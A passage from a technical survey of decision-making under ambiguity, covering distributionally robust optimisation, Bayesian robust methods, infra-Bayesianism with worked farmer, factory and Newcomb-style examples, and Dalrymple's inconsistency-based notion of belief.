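The farmer's range of 0.4 to 0.7 came from two agronomists. A designer with records instead of advisers can build the set of distributions from those records. Operations researchers call this *distributionally robust optimisation* and developed most of its methods after 2010, although Herbert Scarf solved an inventory problem in a similar way in 1958.

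The designer chooses a centre, a measure of distance between distributions, and a radius. The centre is a distribution fitted to the data, most simply the *empirical distribution*, which gives each recorded outcome the same probability. The set contains every distribution within the radius of the centre, and the agent picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set.

### One factory, two distances

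Suppose a factory needs one megawatt-hour of electricity a day. It can sign a contract at $55 or buy at the market price, which was $20, $30, $40 and $110 on the four days on record. These prices average $50, so a factory that trusts its records buys on the market.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Raising all four prices by $5 gives a distance of 5, and so does moving the quarter of the probability at $110 to $130. Within a radius of ε, the worst average price is therefore 50 + ε, and the contract is better when ε exceeds 5.

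With a more complicated cost, nobody can check the infinitely many distributions in the set one by one. A *dual form* replaces that search with a search over a single number λ. For a cost f and recorded outcomes ξ₁ to ξₙ,

$$\sup_{Q}\,E_Q[f]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[f(z)-\lambda|z-\xi_i|\big]\Big\}.$$

An opponent may move each record to any value, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. Suppose the loss is linear with slope a and the outcome is unbounded. If λ is below |a|, the opponent gains without limit by moving records further, and if λ is at least |a|, the opponent gains nothing by moving them. The best λ is therefore |a|, and the worst-case average loss is the average over the records plus ε|a|. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses this formula for a group of energy sources that trade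 electricity as one plant.

For a limit η on relative entropy, the entropy formula gives a similar dual:

$$\sup_{Q}\,E_Q[f]=\min_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\eta+\lambda\log E_P[e^{f/\lambda}]\big\}.$$

*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2021) derives that, for small η, this is close to the mean cost plus √(2η) times the cost's standard deviation. The factory's recorded prices have a standard deviation of about $35, so the contract becomes the better choice when η reaches about 0.01.

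Under relative entropy, the opponent can reweight the four recorded prices but not add new ones, so the worst average price cannot exceed $110, however large the radius. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, criticise such sets for leaving out relevant distributions. The omission is serious for a factory with four records, but it matters less if the designer centres the set on a smooth curve fitted to the prices.

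### Contamination without a ceiling

A contamination set avoids this gap because it lets a fraction ε of the probability fall on any price. The worst average price is then (1 − ε) × $50 plus ε times the highest possible price. If the price has no ceiling, the worst case is infinite for any ε above zero, and the factory would sign a contract however high the contract price. With a ceiling of $110, it would sign the $55 contract when ε exceeds 0.083, and with a ceiling of $1,000, when ε exceeds 0.005.

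Bayesians with one prior face a related problem, since a small change in the prior can have a large effect on the best decision. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, gives an example, due to Joseph Kadane and David Chuang, of an agent who estimates a number under squared error. The best estimate is the mean of the agent's belief, so moving 1% of the probability to the value 10,000 raises the estimate by about 100. More generally, moving a fraction 1/n of the probability to the value n² raises it by about n, so the effect can keep growing as the fraction moved shrinks.

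Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, take the ceiling from the data:

1. Use part of the data to fit a score for how unusual an outcome is.
2. Use the other m observations to choose a cut-off. The outcomes below it, called the *bulk*, must contain at least 1 − γ of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Allow contamination only inside the bulk, and minimise (1 − ε) times the average cost there plus ε times the highest cost there.

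The procedure needs a γ of at least √(log(2/δ)/2m). With 500 observations in the second step and 95% confidence, this is about 0.06, so the designer can't certify that the bulk holds more than about 94% of the probability. Chen and colleagues bound the loss from outcomes outside the bulk separately, by assuming that large losses are rare enough. Their bound depends on how much contamination will occur and how much of it will fall inside the bulk. The designer can't learn either quantity from the training data, so the bound shows where the risk comes from but can't be calculated before the decision takes effect.

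In one experiment, they trained linear models on house prices in the eastern half of California and tested them on the western fifth. Their method had an average error of $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary fitting. Here robustness improved average performance because the test data differed from the training data. In another experiment, a shop ordered five products whose demand sometimes surged. When surges made up 10% or 20% of the test data, their method gave the best trade-off between the mean and the variance of cost. Without surges, a large ε made the method too conservative.

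In a third experiment, they trained classifiers on online comments and measured accuracy overall and in the worst of 16 groups, defined by the identity a comment mentions and the comment's correct label.

| Training objective | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Worst mixture of groups | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Worst mixture of groups, with contamination inside a bulk | 82.8% | 51.6% |

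Adding contamination improved both overall and worst-group accuracy compared with using the worst mixture alone. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered overall accuracy by 6.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points. But each comment has one of two labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time in every group, and the worst group's 51.6% is hardly better than that.

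### What Bayesian versions average over and what they guard against

A Bayesian designer has a posterior as well as data, and can average over some kinds of uncertainty while guarding against others. Watson and Holmes start with the posterior and take the worst case over every distribution within a relative-entropy limit of it. This guards against errors in the posterior from either the prior or the likelihood. They average only within each distribution in the set.

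Given a sample from the posterior, the worst-case distribution is simple to calculate. Multiplying the weight of each draw by exp(λ × loss) gives the distribution without refitting the model, and a larger radius means a larger λ. Watson and Holmes also prove that relative entropy is the only distance in a broad class for which updating the worst-case distribution on two batches of data gives the same result as updating it on all the data at once.

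One of their examples is an invented decision about whether to fund a vaccine, based on a model with 28 parameters. The existing policy had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination but a higher variance, and a very small radius reversed the ranking. They then drew random distributions around the posterior and counted how often each policy was best. The existing policy usually was, even when the random distributions were far from the posterior. The two checks disagree because a random error may help or harm a policy, while a worst-case error always shifts probability towards the policy's largest losses.

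Shapiro and colleagues average over the parameter and guard against errors in the likelihood. For a decision x with cost G, their *Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation* solves

$$\min_x\;E_{\theta\mid\text{data}}\Big[\sup_{Q\in\mathcal M^\theta}E_Q[G(x,\xi)]\Big],$$

where 𝓜^θ is a set of distributions around the likelihood for parameter value θ. A farmer who used it would average over the two agronomists and guard against errors in each one's model. (Hansen and Sargent's penalty on departures from each model, which led the farmer to crop B, is the same idea with a price instead of a limit.) If every set 𝓜^θ contains only the likelihood itself, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If the sets are the same for every θ, the posterior drops out and the problem is ordinary distributionally robust optimisation.

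More data doesn't always remove the need to guard against the worst case. Shapiro and colleagues show that when no parameter value gives the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on the value whose distribution is closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the agent becomes certain of a model that is still wrong.

### Which errors learning removes

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, guard against errors in both the posterior and the likelihood, with a separate radius for each. If the radii ε and δ are small and the distance is relative entropy or a similar smooth measure, the worst expected cost is approximately

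$$E[\text{cost}]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\sigma_\theta\big(E[\text{cost}\mid\theta]\big)+\sqrt{2\delta}\;E_\theta\big[\sigma(\text{cost}\mid\theta)\big].$$

The middle term measures how much the expected cost varies with the parameter, and it disappears once the agent knows the parameter. The last term measures how much the cost varies even when the parameter is known, and learning usually doesn't remove it.

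Their example is a seller who sets a price p. Demand has a mean of a + bp and a known standard deviation of 3. Under the seller's posterior, a has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.75, while b has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5, so the seller isn't sure that a higher price lowers demand. An ordinary Bayesian charges $5 and expects $12.50 in revenue. *Sensitivity* in the table below is √2 times the relevant standard deviation, and multiplying it by the square root of the radius gives the loss in worst-case revenue. The last column uses the formula with both radii set to 0.01.

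| Variance of the posterior | Posterior sensitivity at $5 | Likelihood sensitivity at $5 | Best robust price |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 88.5 | 21.2 | $2.68 |
| One quarter | 44.3 | 21.2 | $3.38 |
| Zero | 0 | 21.2 | $4.58 |

Learning raises the robust price towards $5, but even a seller who knows a and b exactly charges less than $5, because the assumed distribution of demand around its mean could be wrong. The likelihood sensitivity is the same in every row only because the seller knows the standard deviation of demand.

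Cutting the price from $5 to $4 lowers posterior sensitivity by 36% but expected revenue by only 4%, to $12, because expected revenue changes little near its maximum. Cutting the price to $2.68 lowers expected revenue to $9.81 but raises worst-case revenue from about $1.50 to $6.10. These figures come from an invented problem, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how well the method would work with real customers.

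### An opponent who changes the inputs

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* puts the radius around a variable instead of a distribution. After a doctor chooses a treatment, an opponent may shift a variable such as the patient's cholesterol reading by up to ε, in whichever direction does the most harm. The doctor still has an ordinary posterior for how patients respond to each treatment. Averaging over this posterior gives the probability that each treatment has the best worst-case outcome, and the method selects the past patient's record that should most reduce the uncertainty about which treatment that is.

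In a simulation with three possible decisions, the method started with 100 examples and could add more from a pool of 299. With radii of 0.3 and 0.5, it had better average, worst-case and bottom-tenth results on 500 test cases under perturbation than five other ways of choosing examples. Without perturbation, a method that did not account for the opponent identified the best decision more often. Smaller radii worked best when the test perturbations were at most 0.1, while radii of 0.3 and 0.5 did better when they were up to 0.3. In a test on scheduling follow-up visits, using records of osteoarthritis patients, the method did well with a radius of 0.7 but badly with 20.

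### Letting Nature choose the prior

An earlier approach, in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), used no radius. The paper studies agents that learn by acting in an unknown Markov decision process. Nature chooses the prior over these processes without seeing the agent's policy. If Nature could choose any process and wanted to minimise reward, it would pick one that gives no reward, and all policies would be equally bad. The paper therefore uses regret, defined here as the difference between the agent's expected total reward and that of someone who knows the process.

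With finitely many processes, a fixed number of steps and randomised policies, the game has a solution for the same reason Wald's does. The worst prior depends on the task. For an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout chances, and discounts each later reward by a further 10%, it is nearly uniform. In tests with 16 possible processes, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. With infinitely many processes, their algorithm finds only approximate solutions, and they left open whether an exact one exists.

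As in Wald's problem, a policy that is best for the worst prior need not be minimax. Later Bayesian work, such as that of Gotoh and colleagues, restricts Nature to distributions near a posterior. This uses what the agent has already learned, but it requires choosing a radius around the posterior.

### What each radius guarantees

A designer can set the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With that probability, the true expected cost of every decision is no higher than its worst-case expected cost over the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, explain that Wasserstein sets can give this guarantee but relative-entropy sets typically can't. If prices vary continuously, for example, the true distribution is infinitely far in relative entropy from any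 finite list of records.

The guarantee can require far more data than the decision needs. Suppose the factory knows that prices are independent from day to day and always between $0 and $200. A Wasserstein radius of 200 × √(log(40)/(2n)) is then enough for 95% coverage with n records, by the inequality that Chen and colleagues use to find the bulk. With four records the radius is about $136, so the factory signs the contract. It would need about 3,000 records with the same average and spread before the radius fell below $5 and it could buy on the market. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average price would fall below $55 after about 200 such records. The radius is so wide because the guarantee covers every possible cost function at once, while the factory's decision depends only on the average price.

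Other rules promise less and usually allow a smaller radius:

| How the designer sets the radius | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| The set contains the true distribution with probability 95% | With that probability, a ceiling on the expected cost of every decision, if future outcomes follow the same distribution as the records |
| The worst-case value holds often enough on data kept aside | A ceiling that has worked at the chosen rate on those data |
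| The decision has the lowest average cost on data kept aside | No ceiling, but a check on how much average performance the radius costs |
| The designer picks a budget | A ceiling that holds if the future distribution lies within the radius |

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the rule in the second row for a buyer who pays 1 for each unit ordered and 20 for each unit short. If no radius on its list meets the target, the method keeps doubling the largest until one does. In the extreme, the buyer orders the maximum every time, which always meets the target but means paying for stock that is rarely needed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) discusses another radius, based on a method that predicts a range containing the next outcome at a chosen rate.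 That radius controls one quantile of the outcome but doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

The rules based on past data cannot find the right radius for a change that has not yet happened. Chen and colleagues point out that clean training data can't identify the true share of future contamination, so they treat ε as a budget. For the house prices, they chose ε by leaving out whole areas of eastern California in turn, which imitates the move to the west. This works only as far as the designer can guess what kind of change is coming. Watson and Holmes consider the choice of a relative-entropy radius an open problem. As one aid, they suggest translating the radius into a share of probability. In a study of breast cancer screening, radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 corresponded to moving 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability to worse outcomes.

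### Is a radius a prior under another name?

A Bayesian can object that the designer has still chosen a prior. A factory with a radius just above $5 makes the same decision as one that expects an average price just above $55. Similarly, Watson and Holmes show that Bayes' theorem gives their tilted posterior if the original prior is first multiplied by exp(λ × loss). If a designer adjusts the radius until the decision looks sensible, it might be more honest to adjust the prior openly.

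One reply is that this implied prior, which Watson and Holmes call an "action specific prior", changes with the decision. Suppose a power station sells electricity on the same market and uses the same records and radius of $5. Its worst case is a low price, so it acts as if the average were $45, while the factory acts as if it were $55. The correction in the virtual power plant formula is proportional to net exposure to the market, so a company that owned both and bought as much as it sold would need no protection. No single prior for the price produces all three results.

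That reply shows that a radius isn't a belief about prices, but it doesn't justify any particular radius. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) derives the set from a posterior over models and a separate caution parameter, α, which the designer chooses. In one version, no group of models may receive a weight greater than 1/(1 − α) times its posterior probability. If the farmer trusts the agronomists equally and α is 1/4, each agronomist's weight can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, so p ranges from 0.5 to 0.6. Both crops then guarantee an expected payoff of 4, and a more cautious farmer who doesn't randomise plants B. As evidence accumulates in favour of one agronomist, the range shrinks to a single value without any change in α.

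Stanca keeps the single prior and measures how much the expected utility of the chosen act can change when the prior varies. In a climate example, distributions with heavier tails are more robust by this measure. But the designer still has to choose the set of permitted changes to the prior.

Van Oosten and Wang's set shrinks whenever the posterior settles on one model, even if that model is wrong. They use a separate layer, based on relative entropy, to handle the possibility that every model is wrong. The size of that layer, like the likelihood radius of Gotoh and colleagues and the contamination share of Chen and colleagues, depends on errors that past data may not reveal. The Bayesian's objection still largely applies to such errors, because the designer has to judge how large they might be, just as a Bayesian has to judge how probable they are.

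## Infra-Bayesianism: worst-case beliefs for learning agents, 2020 to 2026

Shapiro and colleagues showed that a Bayesian whose models are all wrong becomes certain of the one closest to the truth when the data are repeated draws from one fixed distribution. But an agent that acts for years in a changing world, among other agents, may not settle on any model. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for such agents. It combines a prior with sets of distributions and has an update rule that holds the agent to its original plan. Kosoy works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and wanted guarantees that could apply to a system acting in the real world.

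### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and collects rewards. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible environments, and *realizability* is the assumption that this prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the agent's predictions will eventually match the true probabilities as long as it keeps to one policy, meaning one decision rule for the whole sequence of actions. The agent may still be wrong about what would happen under other policies.

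Without realizability, the predictions can fail badly. Suppose a Bayesian predicts coin tosses assuming that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, this converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best a fixed bias can do. Now suppose the sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the formula gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome of that run. The next run consists entirely of the other outcome and is twice as long, so each spell of bad predictions lasts longer than the one before.

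Adding the doubling pattern to the prior would fix this case, but Kosoy argued in an interview with Filan (2021) that no such additions can fix every case. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. But the real world contains the agent, and often other agents just as complex. An agent given an exact prediction of its next act could also do the opposite. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because every hypothesis in their prior is.

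A reader of Gelb's introduction objected that an agent can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it. For example, suppose a function takes a network of points and links and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the largest group with no links between them. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but an agent can distinguish them with one query, because a network of n points with every link present gives n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that for realizability to hold in practice, people would have to write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can learn from and that includes an exact description of the universe. That reply seems fair for agents in the open world, but not for one that plays chess.

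### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every second bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability one to this hypothesis, whatever it implies about the remaining bits. The remaining bits may follow a pattern too complex for any computer. An ordinary prior over the same sequences would have to imply some prediction about those bits.

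When the agent also acts, the credal set depends on its policy. A *causal law* is a function Λ that assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories of actions and observations. Suppose the farmer hypothesizes that the greenhouse crop pays 4 every year and that nothing constrains the outdoor crops. The credal set then contains a single distribution for the policy of always planting in the greenhouse, but every distribution over crop A's harvests for the policy of always planting crop A.

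The agent has a prior with weight wᵢ on each law Λᵢ. It averages over the laws and takes the worst case within each one:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}E_\mu[u].$$

Suppose the farmer gives equal weight to two laws. The first puts the probability p of a dry year between 0 and 0.3, and the second puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. Crop A guarantees 7 under the first law and 3 under the second, so it is worth 5. Crop B guarantees 2 and 3.6 respectively, so it is worth 2.8. Averaging the two ranges into a single range, from 0.2 to 0.5, and taking the worst case over that range gives the same values. For a single decision, the method is therefore Gamma-minimax with a set built from several smaller ones.

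The separate laws matter when the agent learns. Kosoy told Filan that if the true environment fits one of them, the agent can discover this and exploit it, even though no law describes the environment in full. Not every law gives the agent something to learn. Past years help it predict the next one if p is unknown but fixed, but not if Nature may pick a new p from the range every year.

Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet. A questioner will ask one of two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins 1.1, a wrong one loses 1, and the player may decline. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question doesn't depend on how they would bet will accept, because whatever joint probabilities they hold, either "yes" or "no" has at least an even chance of being right, and betting on it is worth at least 0.05. But the questioner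 can foresee the bets and ask a question the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian then wins only if both bets would be right, which happens a quarter of the time, and so loses 0.475 a round on average. An agent whose credal set includes every way of choosing the question declines, because every pattern of bets loses on average in the worst case.

The loss depends on the Bayesian's causal assumption. Gelb notes that the Bayesian could avoid the loss by dropping this assumption, but considers the resulting causal structure odd. It may not be so odd when a good predictor is involved.

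### Carrying value over from the other branch

The farmer who allowed every p from 0.1 to 0.9 planned to follow the forecast, which guaranteed an average of 5.16, but abandoned the plan after updating each prior. Kosoy and Appel found that a set of distributions doesn't hold enough information to prevent this change of plan, so they added more.

An *affine measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Neither number is negative. It values a payoff function f at

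$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b.$$

An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures, and the value of f under it is the lowest value that any member gives. The full definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, among other conditions, and normalises it so that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. An ordinary credal set is the special case where λ is 1 and b is 0 for every member.

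The finite version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed is enough to work through the farmer's case. After a forecast of "wet", the farmer does the following for each prior:

1. Keep the probabilities that the prior gave to "wet" forecasts in wet years and in dry years, without rescaling them to add up to one.
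2. Work out what the plan would have earned after a "dry" forecast, weighted by its probability under that prior, and add this to the constant.
3. Value each crop by its payoffs under the weights from step 1, plus the constant.

All these quantities change linearly with p, so the two ends of the range are enough.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a wet year | 0.72 | 0.08 | |
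| Weight on a dry year | 0.02 | 0.18 | |
| Constant | 0.84 | 4.36 | |
| Crop A | 8.04 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Crop B | 2.40 | 5.60 | 2.40 |
| Greenhouse | 3.80 | 5.40 | 3.80 |

Crop A stays ahead, with the same guarantee of 5.16 as the original plan. A similar calculation after "dry" keeps crop B. The earlier method went wrong because it judged crop A at p = 0.9 and ignored everything else about that prior. At p = 0.9, a "wet" forecast has a probability of only 0.26, and the plan gets most of its value from the "dry" forecast. The weights are small because of that low probability, and the constant is large because it includes the value from the "dry" forecast.

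Bayes' theorem is the special case with one prior. If the only prior is p = 0.5, the weights are 0.4 and 0.1 and the constant is 2.6. The constant adds the same amount to every crop, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, which is the ordinary posterior.

With several priors, the constants depend on what the farmer planned to do after the other forecast. If the farmer had planned to plant in the greenhouse after "dry", the constants would be 1.04 and 2.96. Crop A would then guarantee 3.76 and the greenhouse crop 4, so the farmer would plant in the greenhouse after "wet" too. Unlike a Bayesian, the agent therefore can't update its beliefs before considering payoffs. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences among acts. Kosoy and Appel mainly added its use in a theory of learning agents.

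When the agent has a prior over several laws, it updates each law in this way and then reweights them as in Bayes' rule, but with the amount still at stake under each law in place of the probability of the observation. This amount is the gap between the law's value if everything from now on goes as well as possible and its value if everything goes as badly as possible. For a single distribution, the gap equals the probability of the observation.

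### Predictors that anticipate the agent

The constant also changes how an agent deals with someone who can predict it. In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that considers only the present branch refuses to pay after heads, because paying would just lose it $100. The constant carries over the value of the tails branch, so an agent that includes it pays.

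Causal laws don't let the environment depend directly on the agent's policy, so Kosoy and Appel represent the predictor in *Newcomb's problem* indirectly. In this problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Causal decision theory*, which considers only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed.

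The infra-Bayesian agent's law allows the predictor to have made either prediction but treats a wrong prediction as infinitely good for the agent, so the worst case is always a correct prediction. That worst case pays $1 million if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. Kosoy told Filan that the infinite payoff began as an ad hoc device. A later version represents a wrong prediction as a contradiction, which has an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention.

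*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works this out for agents that face the same problem repeatedly. One of its examples also tests *evidential decision theory*, which treats an act as evidence about the state and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because payment is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it doesn't affect whether there are any. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, a policy that costs $10,000 on average, compared with $10,990 for a policy of paying.

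The method works only if the agent can expose a wrong prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take the $1,000, the agent sees an empty box and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. The worst case can still be an empty box whatever the agent would have done with a full one, so the agent has no reason to adopt a policy of leaving the $1,000. Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition *pseudocausality*, which requires that what happens not depend on the agent's choices in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy described it to Filan as a fairness condition on decision problems, which is reasonable, but it excludes a case that people argue about.

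### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation. The program stores only the corner points of each set of affine measures. The update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and the program never has to search the rest of the set. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as a choice between two slot machines. When given a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four such problems.

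In one test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which pays out with a probability of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents, but each of those started out certain that both probabilities were at particular ends of their ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the ranges would also have led a Bayesian agent to choose the second arm. The test shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't determine, but it doesn't show that an agent with a sensible prior would do worse.

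In a second test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also had a trap that occasionally subtracted 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was which, but it took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. Regret is again how far an agent falls short of one that knows the true world.

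| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, and a much less accurate prior would have been enough. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off on 1% of pulls. If q is the probability of a risky world, a pull of the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10q, which falls below the other arm's 0.3 once q exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better would therefore have avoided that arm after assigning risky worlds a prior probability of just 5%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it doesn't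 need to be given a probability for risky worlds.

The last two rows show the drawback of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls, and the agent hardly ever used the better arm. The median doesn't reflect the Bayesian agent's rare disasters. But if 1% of worlds are risky and a run can lose at most 960, those disasters add at most 9.6 to its average regret, and the infra-Bayesian agent still does worse.

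Aryal and colleagues also ran a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, up to $10 in the opaque one, and a predictor that is right with probability α. Taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switched at that point. This confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly. But the test involved no learning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and no worst-case reasoning, because each policy had a single expected payoff.

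### Does the worst case paralyse the agent?

*Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* raises the worry that an agent that prepares for the worst might never do anything, with the caveat that this worry may rest on a misunderstanding. The agent could remain so uncertain about the world that it always picks the null action, because every other action is a bad idea under some hypothesis.

The usual reply is that infra-Bayesian agents take the worst case only within each law and average across laws. Suppose the farmer gives weight w to a law under which locusts may eat every crop, including the one in the greenhouse, and the remaining weight to an ordinary model with p = 1/2. Every crop is worth 0 under the locust law, so crop A is worth 5(1 − w) overall and the greenhouse crop 4(1 − w), and the farmer still prefers A for any w below 1. In general, a law that gives every act the same worst-case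 value does not affect the choice. If another law limits how often locusts come, the farmer can learn that it holds and plan accordingly. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about matters that none of its laws constrain.

The reply doesn't cover laws under which doing nothing is safer. If the greenhouse keeps locusts out, its crop is worth 4 under both laws, and the farmer plants A only if w is below 0.2. This is ordinary caution that depends on a weight, as a Bayesian's would. But if the designer puts the locusts and the ordinary model in one credal set without weights, crop A is worth 0 in the worst case, so the farmer always plants in the greenhouse.

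Aryal and colleagues' agent was in this last position. They put "safe" and "risky" into one set, and the agent gave up the better arm in a world where the danger was rare. Two separate laws with prior weights would have restored the Bayesian agent's results, but also its dependence on the prior. So whether an infra-Bayesian agent is too timid depends on which questions the designer leaves without probabilities, a choice the theory doesn't settle. The theory does justify using the worst case inside each set, rather than a milder rule, because if the truth satisfies a law, a policy will earn on average at least its lowest value under that law.

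### Beliefs as degrees of inconsistency

In July 2026 David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical foundations for AI safety, published an introduction to a still broader notion of belief. He defines a belief as a function that assigns each probability distribution a number from zero to infinity, measuring how inconsistent the distribution is with the belief. A credal set is the special case that assigns zero to its members and infinity to all other distributions. Adding the functions combines the beliefs. The function has the same form as the penalty c(Q) in variational preferences, but it describes what the agent believes and doesn't by itself determine a choice.

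A Bayesian prior P becomes the relative entropy KL(Q, P). An observation z gives zero to the distributions that are certain of z and infinity to the rest. For any Q that is certain of z, the sum of the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathrm{KL}\big(Q,P(\cdot\mid z)\big)-\log P(z).$$

The first term on the right is the belief of someone who holds the ordinary posterior, so addition reproduces Bayes' theorem. The second term is the same for every such Q and measures how badly the observation fits the prior. Bayesian updating discards this term when it rescales the probabilities. Dalrymple would keep it as a running record of how far the data have contradicted the model as a whole.

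His case against single distributions resembles Gelb's bet. A coin is noticeably biased, but you don't know in which direction, and a predictor may have chosen it based on a prediction of your bet. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair die with a 45% chance of winning. Any single probability of heads gives one side of the coin at least a 50% chance, so the die is never best, although it is clearly the prudent choice. Several readers objected that a Bayesian could assign a high probability to "the coin lands opposite to my bet", in which case either bet on the coin almost always loses and the die is best. Dalrymple answered that these probabilities are conditional on an act and don't come from any single distribution over the coin's outcome. The two sides agree about what to do but disagree about how much a Bayesian may put into a model and still count as one.

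Oliver Richardson raised a more practical difficulty. Specifying one distribution over many variables is already hard, and specifying a function over all such distributions requires far more choices, with less guidance. He and Joseph Halpern had developed *probabilistic dependency graphs*, in which a modeller enters a few local probabilities and a degree of confidence in each, and the graph determines the function. Another reader replied that people who like the graphs can still use them, and that the general definition also allows simpler descriptions. Richardson answered that more freedom can mean more work, because making 300 separate decisions is harder than making ten that determine the rest.

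Dalrymple called the graphs the best notation so far and said he wanted a common form into which such notations could be translated. Richardson still worried that the translation loses information. The farmer could enter the chance of a dry year and the forecast's record in each kind of year, or enter how often each forecast comes up and how often a dry year follows it. Both descriptions may give the same function. But if the forecast's record turns out to be false, a farmer who used the first description knows which number to replace, while one who kept only the function does not.

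## Learning when the environment is only partly specified, 2024 to 2026

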